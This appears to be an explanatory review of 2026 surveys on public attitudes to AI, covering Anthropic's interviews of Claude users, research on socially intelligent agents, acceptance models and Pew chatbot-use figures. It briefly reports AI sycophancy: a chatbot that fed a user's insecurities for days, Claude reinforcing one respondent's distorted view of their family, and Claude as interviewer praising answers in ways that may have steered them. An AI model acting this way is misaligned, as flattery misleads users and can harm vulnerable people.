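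This result depends partly on how far the interviewer pressed people. According to Anthropic, many first talked about productivity and mentioned family or leisure only when Claude asked what the productivity was for. In the blogger's transcript, the user wanted help with research and planning, and Claude asked what that would "free you up to actually do". The question assumes that the help is valuable for what it frees a person to do. If Claude had stopped at the first answer, it would probably have recorded more wishes about work.

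Classifying each person by one main wish also loses a lot of information. Someone who wants AI to handle email so that she can leave work on time could fit under professional excellence, life management or time freedom, but Claude had to choose one. Personal transformation and life management are only 0.2 points apart, so their order means very little.

Anthropic reports that 81% of people said AI had already taken a step towards their vision. The main forms were productivity (32.0%), help with thinking (17.2%), learning (9.9%), building something previously out of reach (8.7%), research (7.2%) and emotional support (6.1%). A step can be small, and someone who wants financial independence may still be far from it, though The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* calls the 81% "a remarkably high fulfilment rate". The wording may also have raised the figure.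 Anthropic gives the question as "Has AI ever taken a step towards that vision for you?", but in the blogger's transcript Claude asked for an example of such a step, which assumes there was one.

### What worried them

| Concern | Share |
|---|---|
| Unreliability, such as invented facts and citations | 26.7% |
| Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Loss of human autonomy and agency | 21.9% |
| Cognitive atrophy, or losing skills through over-reliance | 16.3% |
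| Weak laws and oversight | 14.7% |
| Misinformation | 13.6% |
| Surveillance and privacy | 13.1% |
| Malicious use | 13.0% |
| Loss of meaning and creativity | 11.7% |
| Too many restrictions on AI | 11.7% |
| Wellbeing and dependency | 11.2% |
| Sycophancy | 10.8% |
| Existential risk, including loss of control over AI | 6.7% |

Fewer people mentioned bias (5%), intellectual property (4%), the environment (4%), harm to children and vulnerable groups (3%), democracy (3%) or geopolitics (2%). About 11% had no concerns, and the average was 2.3 concerns per person. Unreliability was the most common concern, but concern about jobs and the economy was the best predictor of overall attitude to AI.

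Nearly as many people complained that AI was too agreeable as that it was too restricted. One American thought Claude had reinforced a distorted view of their family and should have been more critical, while another feared that AI would become "too timid". A company could address some of both complaints, for instance by having its chatbot refuse less often but contradict people more.

The interviewer asked how AI "could be developed" against a person's values, which directs attention to companies and governments rather than the respondent's own habits. More than 11.2% of respondents may therefore worry about their own dependence on AI.

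### Hopes and fears in the same person

Anthropic went back through the interviews looking for five benefits and the harm that goes with each. This time the classifiers counted a subject wherever it was discussed substantially, even if it wasn't the person's main wish. They also separated what people expected from what they had experienced firsthand, which could include seeing something happen to others.

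| Benefit | Mentioned | Firsthand | Harm | Mentioned | Firsthand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 33% | 30% | Cognitive atrophy | 17% | 8% |
| Better decisions | 22% | 19% | Unreliability | 37% | 29% |
| Emotional support | 16% | 13% | Emotional dependence | 12% | 5% |
| Saving time | 50% | 37% | Losing time or getting busier | 18% | 17% |
| Economic gains | 28% | 19% | Economic displacement | 18% | 4% |

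People who raised one side of a pair were more likely than average to raise the other. Anthropic calls this "light and shade" and argues that optimists and pessimists are not separate groups. For example, nearly half of lawyers had experienced unreliability themselves, yet lawyers also reported the highest rate of actual benefits to their decisions. The link was weakest for economic gains and displacement. Among independent workers, such as entrepreneurs and small business owners, 47% reported real economic gains, compared with 14% of employees of institutions, while worry about displacement was spread fairly evenly across jobs.

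How AI affects learning seems to depend on the setting. Of the tradespeople, 45% had seen learning benefits and only 4% had seen cognitive atrophy. More than half of students had experienced benefits, but 16% had noticed atrophy. So had 24% of teachers, presumably in their students. Anthropic suggests that AI helps most when people have chosen to learn, and that students are more tempted to use it as a shortcut.

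### Emotional support and dependence

Counting only main categories understates how often respondents discussed emotional uses. Emotional support came up as a benefit somewhere in 16% of interviews, but it was the main benefit so far for only 6.1% of respondents. Of the 13.7% in the personal transformation category, 21% wanted support with mental health and 5% wanted a romantic connection with AI, or 2.9% and 0.7% of all respondents. These figures are shares of people who brought up the subject, which is a different measure from the share of supportive conversations in Anthropic's logs.

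Even 16% may be too low, because Claude's opening message asked people not to share "anything private such as health details". Someone who had talked to a chatbot while depressed could easily have taken this as a request not to mention those conversations.

Those who valued the support mentioned the agent's patience, constant availability and lack of judgement, much as heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika did in the study by Manoli and colleagues. An Argentine office worker described using AI at 3 a.m., when his wife was asleep and his psychologist unavailable, to get through the time until his medication took effect. He added that it did not replace human contact. A Ukrainian soldier said that in moments close to death, "my AI friends" had pulled him back to life. A woman said that since her mother's death she had no friends or family to confide in, and that Claude had unlimited patience to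 listen.

Others described drawbacks. A South Korean respondent had talked to Claude more when a friendship became strained. The friendship ended, and the respondent told the interviewer, "I should have talked with that friend, not you." An American graduate student had begun telling Claude things they could not tell their partner and said it felt like "an emotional affair". The bereaved woman had nobody else to turn to, whereas the student and the South Korean respondent did. Anthropic's counts do not separate these situations, though the difference probably matters a great deal to whether the support helps people.

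Anthropic says that someone who values emotional support from AI is three times more likely to fear becoming dependent on it. The published percentages show where this figure comes from. Since 16% mentioned support, 12% mentioned dependence and 22% mentioned at least one of them, about 16 + 12 − 22 = 6% mentioned both. If the two were unrelated, one would expect 0.16 × 0.12, or 1.9%. So

observed overlap / expected overlap = 0.06 / (0.16 × 0.12) ≈ 3.1

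Of the 16% of respondents who valued emotional support, about 38% also mentioned dependence, compared with 12% of all respondents. Most of those who valued the support, roughly 10% of all respondents, did not mention dependence.

This was the highest ratio of the five pairs, which ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 in Anthropic's figures. Comparing the ratios is a little unfair, though, because a pair's ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the larger of its two shares. That limit is 2 for saving time, which half of respondents mentioned, and about 6 for emotional support. Correlation is a better basis for comparison. The rounded percentages give a correlation of about 0.3 between support and dependence, still above Anthropic's average of 0.25 for the five pairs.

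The overlap may partly reflect what people happened to talk about. Someone who spends the whole interview on software would mention neither emotional support nor dependence, and this alone would make the two appear together more often than chance. Anthropic's better argument that the tension is real is that people who were excited about emotional support worried more about becoming dependent than about being prevented from getting that support.

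People without a job were twice as likely as average both to raise the subject and to describe some experience of dependence. Health care workers also raised both sides more than average, and were twice as likely as other professionals to talk about using Claude for emotional support. The 5% who had seen dependence firsthand include people who had seen it in someone else as well as those who felt dependent themselves.

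The blogger's interview shows how easily Claude could miss the subject of dependence. The interview was mostly about keeping control of creative and technical work. A couple of years earlier, during a period of stress and illness, a chatbot had left the blogger in a bad mental state for days by feeding their insecurities. The blogger mentioned this only when Claude asked if there was anything else. Claude then asked how AI systems should be designed to avoid such harm, and ended the interview after one more answer. An interviewer interested in dependence would probably have asked what the chatbot had said and why the blogger had kept talking to it.

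### Differences between regions

Claude rated 67% of respondents as positive about AI, meaning a score of at least 5 out of 7, and the share was at least 60% in every country shown. The regional share ranged from about 64% in Western Europe to 76% in Sub-Saharan Africa, with North America at 65% and Latin America and the Caribbean at 74%. Anthropic's regional chart labels the remaining respondents "negative", but they include people rated neutral. About 18% of respondents in Sub-Saharan Africa had no concerns, compared with 8% in North America.

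Wishes and worries varied by region as well:

- Entrepreneurship was a more common wish in Africa, South and Central Asia, the Middle East and Latin America, where some people saw AI as a way to start a business without capital.
- Learning was the main wish of 14% in Central Asia and 13% in South Asia, compared with 8% globally. Life management was most popular in North America and Oceania.
- East Asia had the highest shares for personal transformation (19%) and financial independence (15%), which some respondents linked to supporting their parents.
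- Worry about surveillance and privacy reached 17% in Western Europe but only 7% in East Asia, where cognitive atrophy (18%) and loss of meaning (13%) worried people more than average.

Anthropic's explanations for the greater optimism in poorer regions include that AI has not yet visibly entered many people's work there and that Claude users in these places are probably early adopters. If Claude users in Kampala are less typical of their city than those in San Francisco, the two samples differ in more than nationality. About 23,000 respondents came from North America, 2,000 from Sub-Saharan Africa and under a thousand from Central Asia. North America and Western Europe together supplied nearly half of all respondents, so the "global" figures heavily reflect the views of users there.

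### Who answered and who asked

As Anthropic acknowledges, the respondents had all found Claude useful enough to keep using it, and then volunteered to talk about AI. People who had tried Claude and given up were unlikely to see the invitation, and people who use no chatbot, about half of US adults in Pew's 2026 poll, could not take part. The large sample does not correct for this selection bias.

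Distrust of the company may have kept others from taking part. In a separate survey by Anthropic, only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. People who distrust these companies are probably less willing to spend a quarter of an hour telling one about their hopes.

Anthropic also notes that asking for a positive vision first, and then for whatever might go against it, could have led people to dwell on tensions and on the positive. It excluded people who did not answer the question about concerns, but says others may have put in less effort by then. It argues that if the interview's structure had produced the overlaps between hopes and fears, the overlaps should have been about equally strong in all five pairs. This is only partly convincing, because some subjects come up more readily than others under the same structure.

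Claude was also not a neutral interviewer. In the blogger's transcript, it called one answer "a powerful image" and another "beautifully articulated". It praised criticism of AI as warmly as enthusiasm, so the praise did not necessarily push people towards either view, but it may have encouraged more dramatic answers. Some respondents criticised Claude directly, but we cannot tell whether others held back without a comparison group interviewed by a human.

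### Interviewing by AI as a survey method

Before the large study, Anthropic tested the interviewer on 1,250 professionals from crowdworking platforms: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. Claude drafted an interview plan from the research goals and the researchers' hypotheses, and staff edited it. Claude then conducted the interviews, and a researcher analysed them with its help. About 98% of participants rated their satisfaction with the format at 5 or more out of 7, and 97% gave similar ratings for how well the conversation had captured their thoughts.

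The test also gave a reason to be cautious about self-reports. In the interviews, 65% of participants described their use of AI as mainly augmentation, where they work on a task with the AI, and 35% as automation, where the AI does the task itself. In Anthropic's records of actual Claude use, augmentation made up 47% of tasks and automation 49%. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the first set counts people and the second counts tasks, and the participants were not necessarily the users in the records. Still, Anthropic accepts that people may see their use as more collaborative than it is.

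In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human interviewers directly. They randomly assigned 41 university students to a typed interview about seeking help with their studies, conducted by either an AI or a trained but non-expert person. The AI asked 31 questions on average and the humans 14, mostly because the AI took 3 seconds to produce a question and the humans took 39. The AI collected 65% more text in total, though individual answers tended to be shorter. Two coders rated how specific the answers were on a five-point scale, and the average was 3.6 for the AI and 3.8 for the humans. With so few students, the true human advantage could be as large as 0.7 points. Five of the 20 students interviewed by the AI skipped at least one question, compared with none of the 21 interviewed by a person. The AI was a small model run on a researcher's own server and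 far weaker than Claude, so a stronger model might have done better.

*When the Interviewer Is a Bot* argues that people may disclose more to an AI interviewer when no human is judging them, but also feel less obliged to elaborate. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI interviewers, cites research in which more conversational chatbots drew more self-disclosure but also slightly more socially desirable answers, so a conversational style may bring back some of the social pressure.

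In *The Fabricated Front*, an independent reanalysis of the 1,250 transcripts Anthropic published, Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026) found a good deal of candour. One software developer said he had finished a task in 16 minutes, hidden this from his employer and taken the rest of the day off. The researchers argue that people confessed such things because Claude had no stake in their competence and no power to punish them. That seems plausible for secrets kept from an employer, but it gives less reason to trust people's opinions about Claude, because Claude was also the interviewer.

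Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), three qualitative researchers at Penn State, raise a more basic objection in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions*. They argue that an AI has no life experience through which to understand people, cannot reflect on how its own assumptions shape an interview, and follows fixed instructions instead of adapting as a person would. The blogger's transcript shows more flexibility than this suggests, since Claude returned late in the interview to a fear the user had mentioned earlier. The researchers also complain that Anthropic did not disclose the prompts or hypotheses behind the follow-up questions. This matters more for the percentages, because without that information outsiders cannot judge how far the interviewer steered people from productivity towards family and leisure.

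### Whether Claude coded the answers correctly

All the percentages depend on Claude's reading of the transcripts. Before publication, Anthropic's staff manually checked the selected quotations for identifying details, but this did not test whether Claude had put people in the right categories.

Van Nuenen and colleagues provide a rough idea of how accurate such coding can be. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 code the 1,250 transcripts for five ways in which AI hides what a worker has done, and two people coded 50 of the transcripts without seeing the model's labels. The model agreed with one on 83% of judgements and with the other on 86%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.66 and 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement. But for one category, whether workers can stand behind AI-assisted work, kappa was only about 0.25. If Claude's accuracy varied as much between categories,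 its coding of some of Anthropic's categories could be quite wrong even though the coding was good on average.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a second analysis of the same interviews, gives some indirect support for the coding because it found a pattern that random labels would not produce. People in jobs where Claude does more of the tasks were more likely to say that AI threatened their role, by 1.3 percentage points for every 10-point increase in exposure. However, Claude inferred both the occupation and the sense of threat from the same conversation, so its mistakes in the two could be related. Anthropic warns that the measures depend on what people happened to mention, and recommends confirming the findings with structured surveys.

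A polemical blog post, flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Says Claude Scores Itself Best Claude*, objects that Anthropic recruited the respondents, built the interviewer, scored the answers and reviewed the economics analysis without outside economists. It also points out that Anthropic rebuilt the productivity scale after almost all the scores on the first version were 6s or 7s out of 7. The post's claims about Anthropic's motives are speculative, but having an outside team recode a sample of the interviews would answer much of the criticism.

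Such a check would need access to the transcripts, which carries a risk for the people interviewed. *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (Northeastern University, 2026) reports that Tianshi Li, a professor at the university, used an ordinary language model to identify some of the people behind the 1,250 supposedly anonymous interviews. Exposing accounts of grief or of an "emotional affair" would do more damage than exposing most opinions about work. For interviews completed after March 23, 2026, Anthropic says it may share data with selected outside researchers, subject to participants' choices. It may also combine answers with aggregated summaries of how people use Claude, and compare the answers of anyone who takes part more than once.

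## Why people support socially skilled AI for others more than for themselves

In Clark and colleagues' 2019 interviews, several people thought an agent could be good company for someone old or isolated, but they did not want to bond with one themselves. Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*. They described a set of AI services to 200 US adults, who rated whether they would seek out each service for themselves and whether they would be glad it existed for others. For every service, the average rating was higher for others.

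The survey ran in April 2026 on Prolific, an opt-in platform for paid studies. Half of the respondents used a chatbot daily and another 29% used one a few times a week, far more than among the general public. Most (72.5%) had never used a robot, although two thirds of the services in the survey involved one. Mathur and colleagues do not present their percentages as estimates of public opinion. The comparison between support for oneself and support for others is more reliable, because each person answered both questions about the same service.

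### What makes an agent seem socially intelligent

The survey began by defining social intelligence in an AI agent as the ability to "recognize, understand, and respond appropriately to human emotions and behaviors". Of the respondents, 89% said they had dealt with an agent that seemed socially intelligent, and of those, 97.2% said it was a chatbot.

Respondents then rated statements about the most advanced agents they knew of. Most (63.5%) agreed that current agents have social intelligence. About 80% found them pleasant and sociable, and 62.5% thought they recognise emotion and respond to it appropriately. Respondents were more divided on whether agents understand right and wrong (50.5% agreed) or follow intentions of their own (34% agreed and 35% disagreed). Evidently, many people think chatbots are socially skilled without believing that they have intentions of their own.

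In their own words, people named these abilities as signs of social intelligence:

| Ability | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Handling the flow of a conversation | 36.0% |
| Communicating in a natural, human way | 31.5% |
| Grasping the user's intent or situation | 30.0% |
| Recognising emotions | 29.5% |
| Expressing empathy | 27.0% |
| Offering help unprompted | 25.0% |
| Doing tasks well | 23.5% |
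| Following social norms | 14.5% |
| Remembering earlier sessions | 12.0% |
| Expressing emotions of its own | 9.5% |

Two researchers developed these categories using a small set of answers, and Claude applied them to the rest. One respondent had thanked a chatbot sarcastically for some bad news, and it had apologised for its tone. Another got angry with a chatbot and liked that it neither flattered them nor overdid the empathy. Only two people said that no machine could be socially intelligent, because machines cannot feel. Few people mentioned an agent's own emotions, which fits what Hernandez and colleagues found earlier: technology workers cared more about an agent noticing feelings than simulating them.

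The definition probably influenced some of these answers. Of the seven abilities people rated, recognising emotion correlated most strongly with overall social intelligence (0.64), but the wording of that item nearly repeats the definition. The correlation was weakest for the AI's ability to follow its own intentions (0.37), which the definition does not mention.

### The size of the gap

Mathur and colleagues wrote four scenarios, two set at home and two in a hospital:

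- **Fall alert:** an agent in the home of an elderly parent alerts you when they fall and seem to need help.
- **Wayfinding:** an agent in a hospital notices that you look confused and gives you directions.
- **Distress alert:** while you are a hospital patient, an agent monitors your emotional state and tells your care team about severe distress.
- **Work support:** an agent at home notices when you are overwhelmed with work and suggests breaks.

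Each scenario had three versions, with a chatbot, an autonomous robot or a teleoperated robot (one that a person controls from a distance). For each of the 12 versions, respondents rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): they would actively seek out the service for themselves, they would actively avoid it, and they would be glad it existed for others who wanted to use it.

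To report the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, Mathur and colleagues converted each rating x to (x − 1)/4, which turns a neutral 3 into 0.5. They call the difference between the last and the first rating the support-adoption gap:

gap = (glad − 1)/4 − (seek − 1)/4 = (glad − seek)/4

The average gap was 0.20, or 0.8 of a point (0.20 × 4) on the original scale. On that scale, the average was about 3.3 for seeking a service and 4.1 for being glad that others could have it. On average, then, people were lukewarm about using these services themselves rather than opposed to it. The 0.8-point gap could mean that most people rated others' access one point higher, or that fewer people rated it two or three points higher.

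The table gives the average over the three agent types for each scenario. Some gaps differ by 0.01 from the difference between the columns because of rounding.

| Scenario | Seek for self | Avoid for self | Glad for others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall alert | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| Wayfinding | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Distress alert | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Work support | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.22 |

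The gap was smallest for the chatbot version of the fall alert (0.14) and largest for both robot versions of work support (0.23). All 12 gaps were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The gap varied mainly because people's willingness to use a service themselves varied more (0.43 to 0.71) than their support for others having it (0.67 to 0.86). For example, replacing a chatbot with a teleoperated robot lowered average willingness to use the service from about 0.61 to 0.53, but lowered support for others having it only from 0.79 to 0.75.

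It is unclear why the fall alert was more attractive than the suggestion to take a break. The two differ in both the stakes and what the agent does, and the survey did not vary these separately.

### Whether people simply do not need the services

The gap may mean only that many people don't need the service themselves. Someone whose parents are dead cannot use a fall alert for them but may be pleased that others can. Mathur and colleagues acknowledge this, and consider avoidance of a service a better measure of rejection than a low rating for seeking it out.

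A study of older adults in Japan provides some support for this explanation. In *Understanding the Connection Among Ikigai, Well-Being, and Home Robot Acceptance* (2023), 11 of 20 participants thought that QT, a home robot, was for people who live alone. One said, "currently I don't need it. I have my wife." Six thought it would suit people older than they were, or themselves at a later age. Three of four people who lived alone were eager to have it.

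However, the avoidance ratings suggest that lack of need is only part of the explanation. People who don't need a service have no reason to seek it or avoid it, so if the scenarios differed only in how many people needed the service, avoidance should have stayed about the same. Instead, it rose from 0.30 for the fall alert to 0.44 for work support, while seeking fell from 0.67 to 0.48. For a teleoperated robot that suggests breaks, people were more inclined to avoid the service (0.48) than to seek it (0.43). This evidence is not conclusive, because people who felt a service was irrelevant to them may have chosen "neutral" for both ratings.

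Some people may doubt that a service would work for them. In the survey *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* (2023), most respondents did not think a companion robot would make them less lonely, and older people were more doubtful. Mathur and colleagues tried to rule out doubts about competence by asking people to assume that each agent performed at least as well as an average human. The agents people rated may therefore be better than the ones they would get, and real willingness to use them could be lower.

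Even with that assumption, people may fear that an agent would misjudge them. Longoni and Bonezzi (2019) found in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence* that people resist medical AI partly because they expect it to overlook what is unique about them. The effect disappeared when the AI was to treat someone else. Such a fear would lead people to support a service more for others than for themselves, even when they need it just as much. It also fits the high ratings for the fall alert, the only one of the four services that monitors someone other than the respondent.

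The wording probably explains another part of the gap. "Glad the service existed for others who wanted to use it" refers to people who have already decided they want the service. Respondents can agree out of respect for that choice without thinking the service is good for those people or for society.

Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, used a more demanding question. Their team overlaps with Mathur's and also recruited through Prolific. They asked 197 people whether certain AI systems should be developed and whether they would use them. Each answer was a yes or a no, scored as 1 or −1, so an average score m means that a share of (m + 1)/2 said yes. For five personal health tools, about 84% said that the tool should be developed and 76% that they would use it. But for five systems that would do a professional's job, the average was 59% on both questions,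 and for some of these the gap ran the other way:

| System | Should be developed | Would use |
|---|---|---|
| IT support specialist | 83% | 89% |
| Elementary school teacher | 38% | 43% |
| Telemarketer | 63% | 46% |

When asked what would change their minds about the professional systems, people most often mentioned effects on society, such as job losses. People are led to consider such effects when asked "Should it be developed?" but not when asked "Are you glad that others can have it?" Whether there is a support-adoption gap therefore depends on the system and on what "support" means in the question.

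People may be much less supportive of others using socially skilled AI for companionship, which none of the four scenarios covered. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults for Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 39% said that chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, 19% said they do more to help, and 27% were not sure. Among adults under 30, who are more likely than older adults to use chatbots for emotional support, 49% said that chatbots do more harm. Some young people may use chatbots this way while thinking it harms users in general, which would be almost the reverse of the support-adoption gap. However, Pew asked about harm and benefit rather than access, and a person could think companion apps are harmful and still want adults to be free to use them.

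### Concerns and limits on recording

Mathur and colleagues also asked people to describe any concerns about the risks or harms of socially intelligent AI, or to write that they had none. More than a third (36.5%) reported no concerns, compared with about 11% of the Claude users whom Anthropic interviewed. Typing that one has no concerns is also the quickest way to finish such a question, so the true share may be lower. The concerns were:

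| Concern | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Less or poorer human connection | 16.5% |
| Privacy of personal data | 16.5% |
| Over-reliance on the agent | 14.0% |
| Misuse or theft of data | 11.5% |
| Weak oversight or accountability | 10.0% |
| Manipulation of users | 10.0% |
| Incorrect responses | 10.0% |
| Loss of jobs | 9.5% |
| Overestimating the agent's social understanding | 8.0% |
| Weaker human skills or judgement | 4.0% |
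| Overestimating the agent's competence at tasks | 3.5% |
| Discomfort with physical robots | 2.0% |

Several of these concerns apply to users in general, such as respondents' worry that people would rely on AI for emotional support instead of on each other. Such worries don't explain why people would be more cautious about their own use than about other people's. Privacy may explain this more easily, since people can feel protective of their own homes while leaving others to decide for themselves.

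The survey included a more detailed privacy question about what a socially intelligent robot at home could use and store. People could tick speech and video, either continuously or only while they were interacting with the robot. The percentages are of all 200 respondents.

| Robot and where it stores data | Speech, during interaction | Speech, continuous | Video, during interaction | Video, continuous |
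|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, local storage | 76.5% | 23.0% | 63.0% | 19.0% |
| Autonomous, cloud storage | 68.5% | 9.0% | 46.0% | 6.0% |
| Teleoperated, local storage | 66.0% | 13.5% | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Teleoperated, cloud storage | 61.0% | 6.5% | 42.0% | 4.5% |

Whether the recording was continuous affected people's willingness to share data much more than where the data went or who controlled the robot. People were also less willing to share data with a teleoperated robot, whose operator could see the data. One respondent found the idea of human-controlled robots in the home scary. The number of people who left the question blank rose from 31 for an autonomous robot with local storage to 72 for a teleoperated one with cloud storage. Many of the blanks were probably refusals, since their number rose as the terms got worse.

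These answers are hard to reconcile with the ratings of the scenarios. A robot can detect a parent's fall only if it is monitoring the parent at the time, and it is unlikely to notice that someone is overwhelmed with work if it monitors them only when they speak to it. Yet at most 23% of respondents would allow continuous recording of speech, and fewer would allow continuous video. The instructions said that the agents could store and process interaction data, but people may not have realised how much monitoring the services would need. If this were explained clearly, fewer people might want such a product than the ratings suggest. A robot could perhaps process what it senses without storing it, but the survey did not offer this option.

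### Usefulness, trust and AI companions

The technology acceptance model traces people's willingness to take up a new tool to two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is the belief that a technology will improve one's performance, and perceived ease of use is the belief that using it takes no effort. As *The technology acceptance model and adopter type analysis* (2025) explains, both beliefs affect a person's attitude to the technology, which in turn affects the intention to use it. Intention is then supposed to lead to use:

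usefulness and ease of use → attitude → intention → use

*Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989) reports two studies in which people's use of a system was more closely related to its perceived usefulness than to its perceived ease of use. Davis suggested that ease of use might matter mainly because it makes a system seem more useful. General-purpose chatbots still fit this pattern fairly well. *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* (2026) found that usefulness was the strongest direct predictor of students' intention to use chatbots in education, followed by enjoyment. Ease of use had no significant direct link with intention.

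The pattern for AI companions seems different. In *Exploring the psychological factors influencing intention to use AI virtual companions*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 712 people in China, aged 18 to 55, who had used companion apps such as Xingye or Maoxiang. They added enjoyment, trust, human-likeness and social anxiety to the model. For each belief or trait, the table gives its correlation with intention to use AI companions and a path coefficient, which estimates the same link with the other beliefs and traits held constant.

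| Belief or trait | Correlation with intention | Path coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Enjoyment | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Human-likeness | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Usefulness | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Social anxiety | 0.31 | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Ease of use | 0.34 | 0.03 (not significant) |

Together, these explained 36% of the variation in intention. Usefulness had a fairly high correlation with intention but a low path coefficient, probably because people who find a companion useful also tend to trust and enjoy it.

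Sun and colleagues report that usefulness was also the least important of the four significant predictors when they used a neural network, which can detect nonlinear relationships. That result appears to come from an error. They ran the network ten times, and the importance scores of the four predictors add up to 1 in eight runs but to 1.81 and 1.72 in the other two. In those two runs, the scores for human-likeness are 0.902 and 0.807, compared with 0.145 to 0.222 in the rest. If these are misprints and the totals should be 1, trust still ranks first, but human-likeness falls from a close second to last, behind usefulness.

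Two of the three trust questions were about leaks of personal information and security, and the third was about reliability. "Trust" in this study therefore mostly means confidence about privacy, which many of Mathur's respondents also worried about. An operator that handles private conversations carelessly could lose users who have no complaint about the companion itself.

Mathur and colleagues found that people were more willing to seek out the services if they thought current agents were socially intelligent (a correlation of 0.40) or rated their own AI literacy highly (0.37). The survey did not measure usefulness, ease of use or trust. Both correlations are in the same range as Sun's, but the two surveys differ in country, product and respondents' experience, so small differences between their correlations mean little.

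The link with social intelligence is stronger than the one Sun and colleagues found for human-likeness. The two ideas are related but distinct. Sun and colleagues asked whether a companion seemed to have self-awareness or "a sense of life", while Mathur's respondents mostly thought of social intelligence as skill at reading people, which an agent can have without seeming alive.

AI literacy is closer to ease of use, since the scale included statements such as "I can skillfully use AI applications". In Sun's model, ease of use was no longer significant once trust, enjoyment and the other factors were included. Literacy could well have lost its significance too if Mathur and colleagues had measured those factors. They adjusted only for how often people used chatbots and robots, which reduced the estimated effect of literacy by about 30% but left it significant.

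The literacy score also combines traits that may have opposite effects on acceptance of AI. It covers skill, following ethical principles, and staying alert to privacy risks and abuse. Mun and colleagues analysed these aspects separately and found that people who often used generative AI were more accepting of it, while those who knew more about AI ethics were less accepting. Both studies relied on self-reports, so a high score may reflect confidence as much as knowledge.

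The gap between support for others' access and for one's own was smaller among people with more favourable views. It was 0.26 among those who strongly disagreed that agents are socially intelligent and 0.13 among those who strongly agreed, though these groups had only 16 and 31 members. Enthusiasts already supported others' access so strongly (0.88) that the gap had little room to grow. The gap also fell from 0.24 in the lowest quarter on literacy to 0.17 in the highest. Since Mathur's respondents used chatbots more than the public does, the gap among all US adults may be somewhat larger than 0.20.

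### From intention to use

None of these recent surveys followed people to see what they did afterwards, but an early test of the technology acceptance model did. In *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1989) gave 107 people a one-hour introduction to a computer system and asked whether they intended to use it. The participants' answers correlated at 0.35 with how much they were using the system 14 weeks later.

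Intention accounted for about 12% of the variation in use, which is the square of the 0.35 correlation between them. Suppose that half of a group intends to use a system and half ends up using it. With a correlation of 0.35, about 67% of those who intended to use it would do so, as would about 33% of those who did not intend to. People can predict their own use more accurately once they have experience of a system. When Davis and colleagues asked about intention again at the end of the 14 weeks, its correlation with use had risen to 0.63.

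The ratings in Mathur's survey probably predict use less well than even the first of these figures. Davis's participants had spent an hour with a real system, whereas Mathur's respondents had only read a sentence or so about an imaginary one. People also can't use a service that nobody sells or that costs too much. Sun's respondents knew the products from experience, which should make their answers more reliable. But they were already users and said only whether they would continue, use the apps more or recommend them, so their answers don't help much in predicting who will start.

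Asking people later how much they used a system does not fully solve the problem. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* (1996) measured people's use of an email system over 15 weeks and concluded that self-reported use may not be a good substitute for measured use.

Intentions may also change when people receive a service they did not ask for. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, 2026) reports that receiving emotional support from AI shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. Two of Mathur's scenarios take place in a hospital, where patients and visitors may have little choice between a person and an agent. Some who would never have sought out an agent may come to accept one after using it there.

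## What American adults think of chatbots in 2026

The people who talked to Anthropic's interviewer and those who rated Mathur's services used chatbots far more than most Americans do. Two surveys on Pew Research Center's probability panel give figures for all US adults. In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 adults about their use of chatbots and views of AI. In June, it asked 3,488 whether chatbots help or hurt people who turn to them for support. The answers seem to conflict, especially among adults under 30, who use chatbots for emotional support more than older adults do but are also the most likely to say chatbots hurt lonely people.

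### What adults use chatbots for

In the February survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults use chatbots and 24% use them daily. Men and women are about equally likely to use them (50% and 47%), as are Republicans and Democrats (49% and 50%), but use rises from 41% of adults with lower incomes to 66% of those with upper incomes. ChatGPT is by far the most popular chatbot, used by 44% of adults, while 3% use Character.AI, the only companion app on Pew's list.

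The table shows what people use chatbots for. The figures by age come from *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) and are shares of everyone in the age group, including people who don't use chatbots. The figures for work cover only people with a job.

| Purpose | Chatbot users | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 86% | 42% | 54% | 53% | 37% | 20% |
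| Tasks at work | 63% | 38% | 41% | 43% | 29% | 18% |
| Fun or entertainment | 51% | 25% | 33% | 36% | 20% | 7% |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 48% | 24% | 34% | 34% | 18% | 5% |
| Medical advice | 42% | 20% | 27% | 25% | 17% | 11% |
| Diet and fitness information | 40% | 20% | 30% | 25% | 14% | 7% |
| News | 27% | 13% | 15% | 17% | 13% | 8% |
| Emotional support or advice | 20% | 10% | 20% | 13% | 4% | 2% |
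| Companionship | 8% | 4% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 1% |

The first two columns are easy to mix up. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, an ABC News article by Guskin and Schreier (2026), reported that 42% of adults who used chatbots searched for information with them, but 42% is the share of all adults. The share of chatbot users is twice as high.

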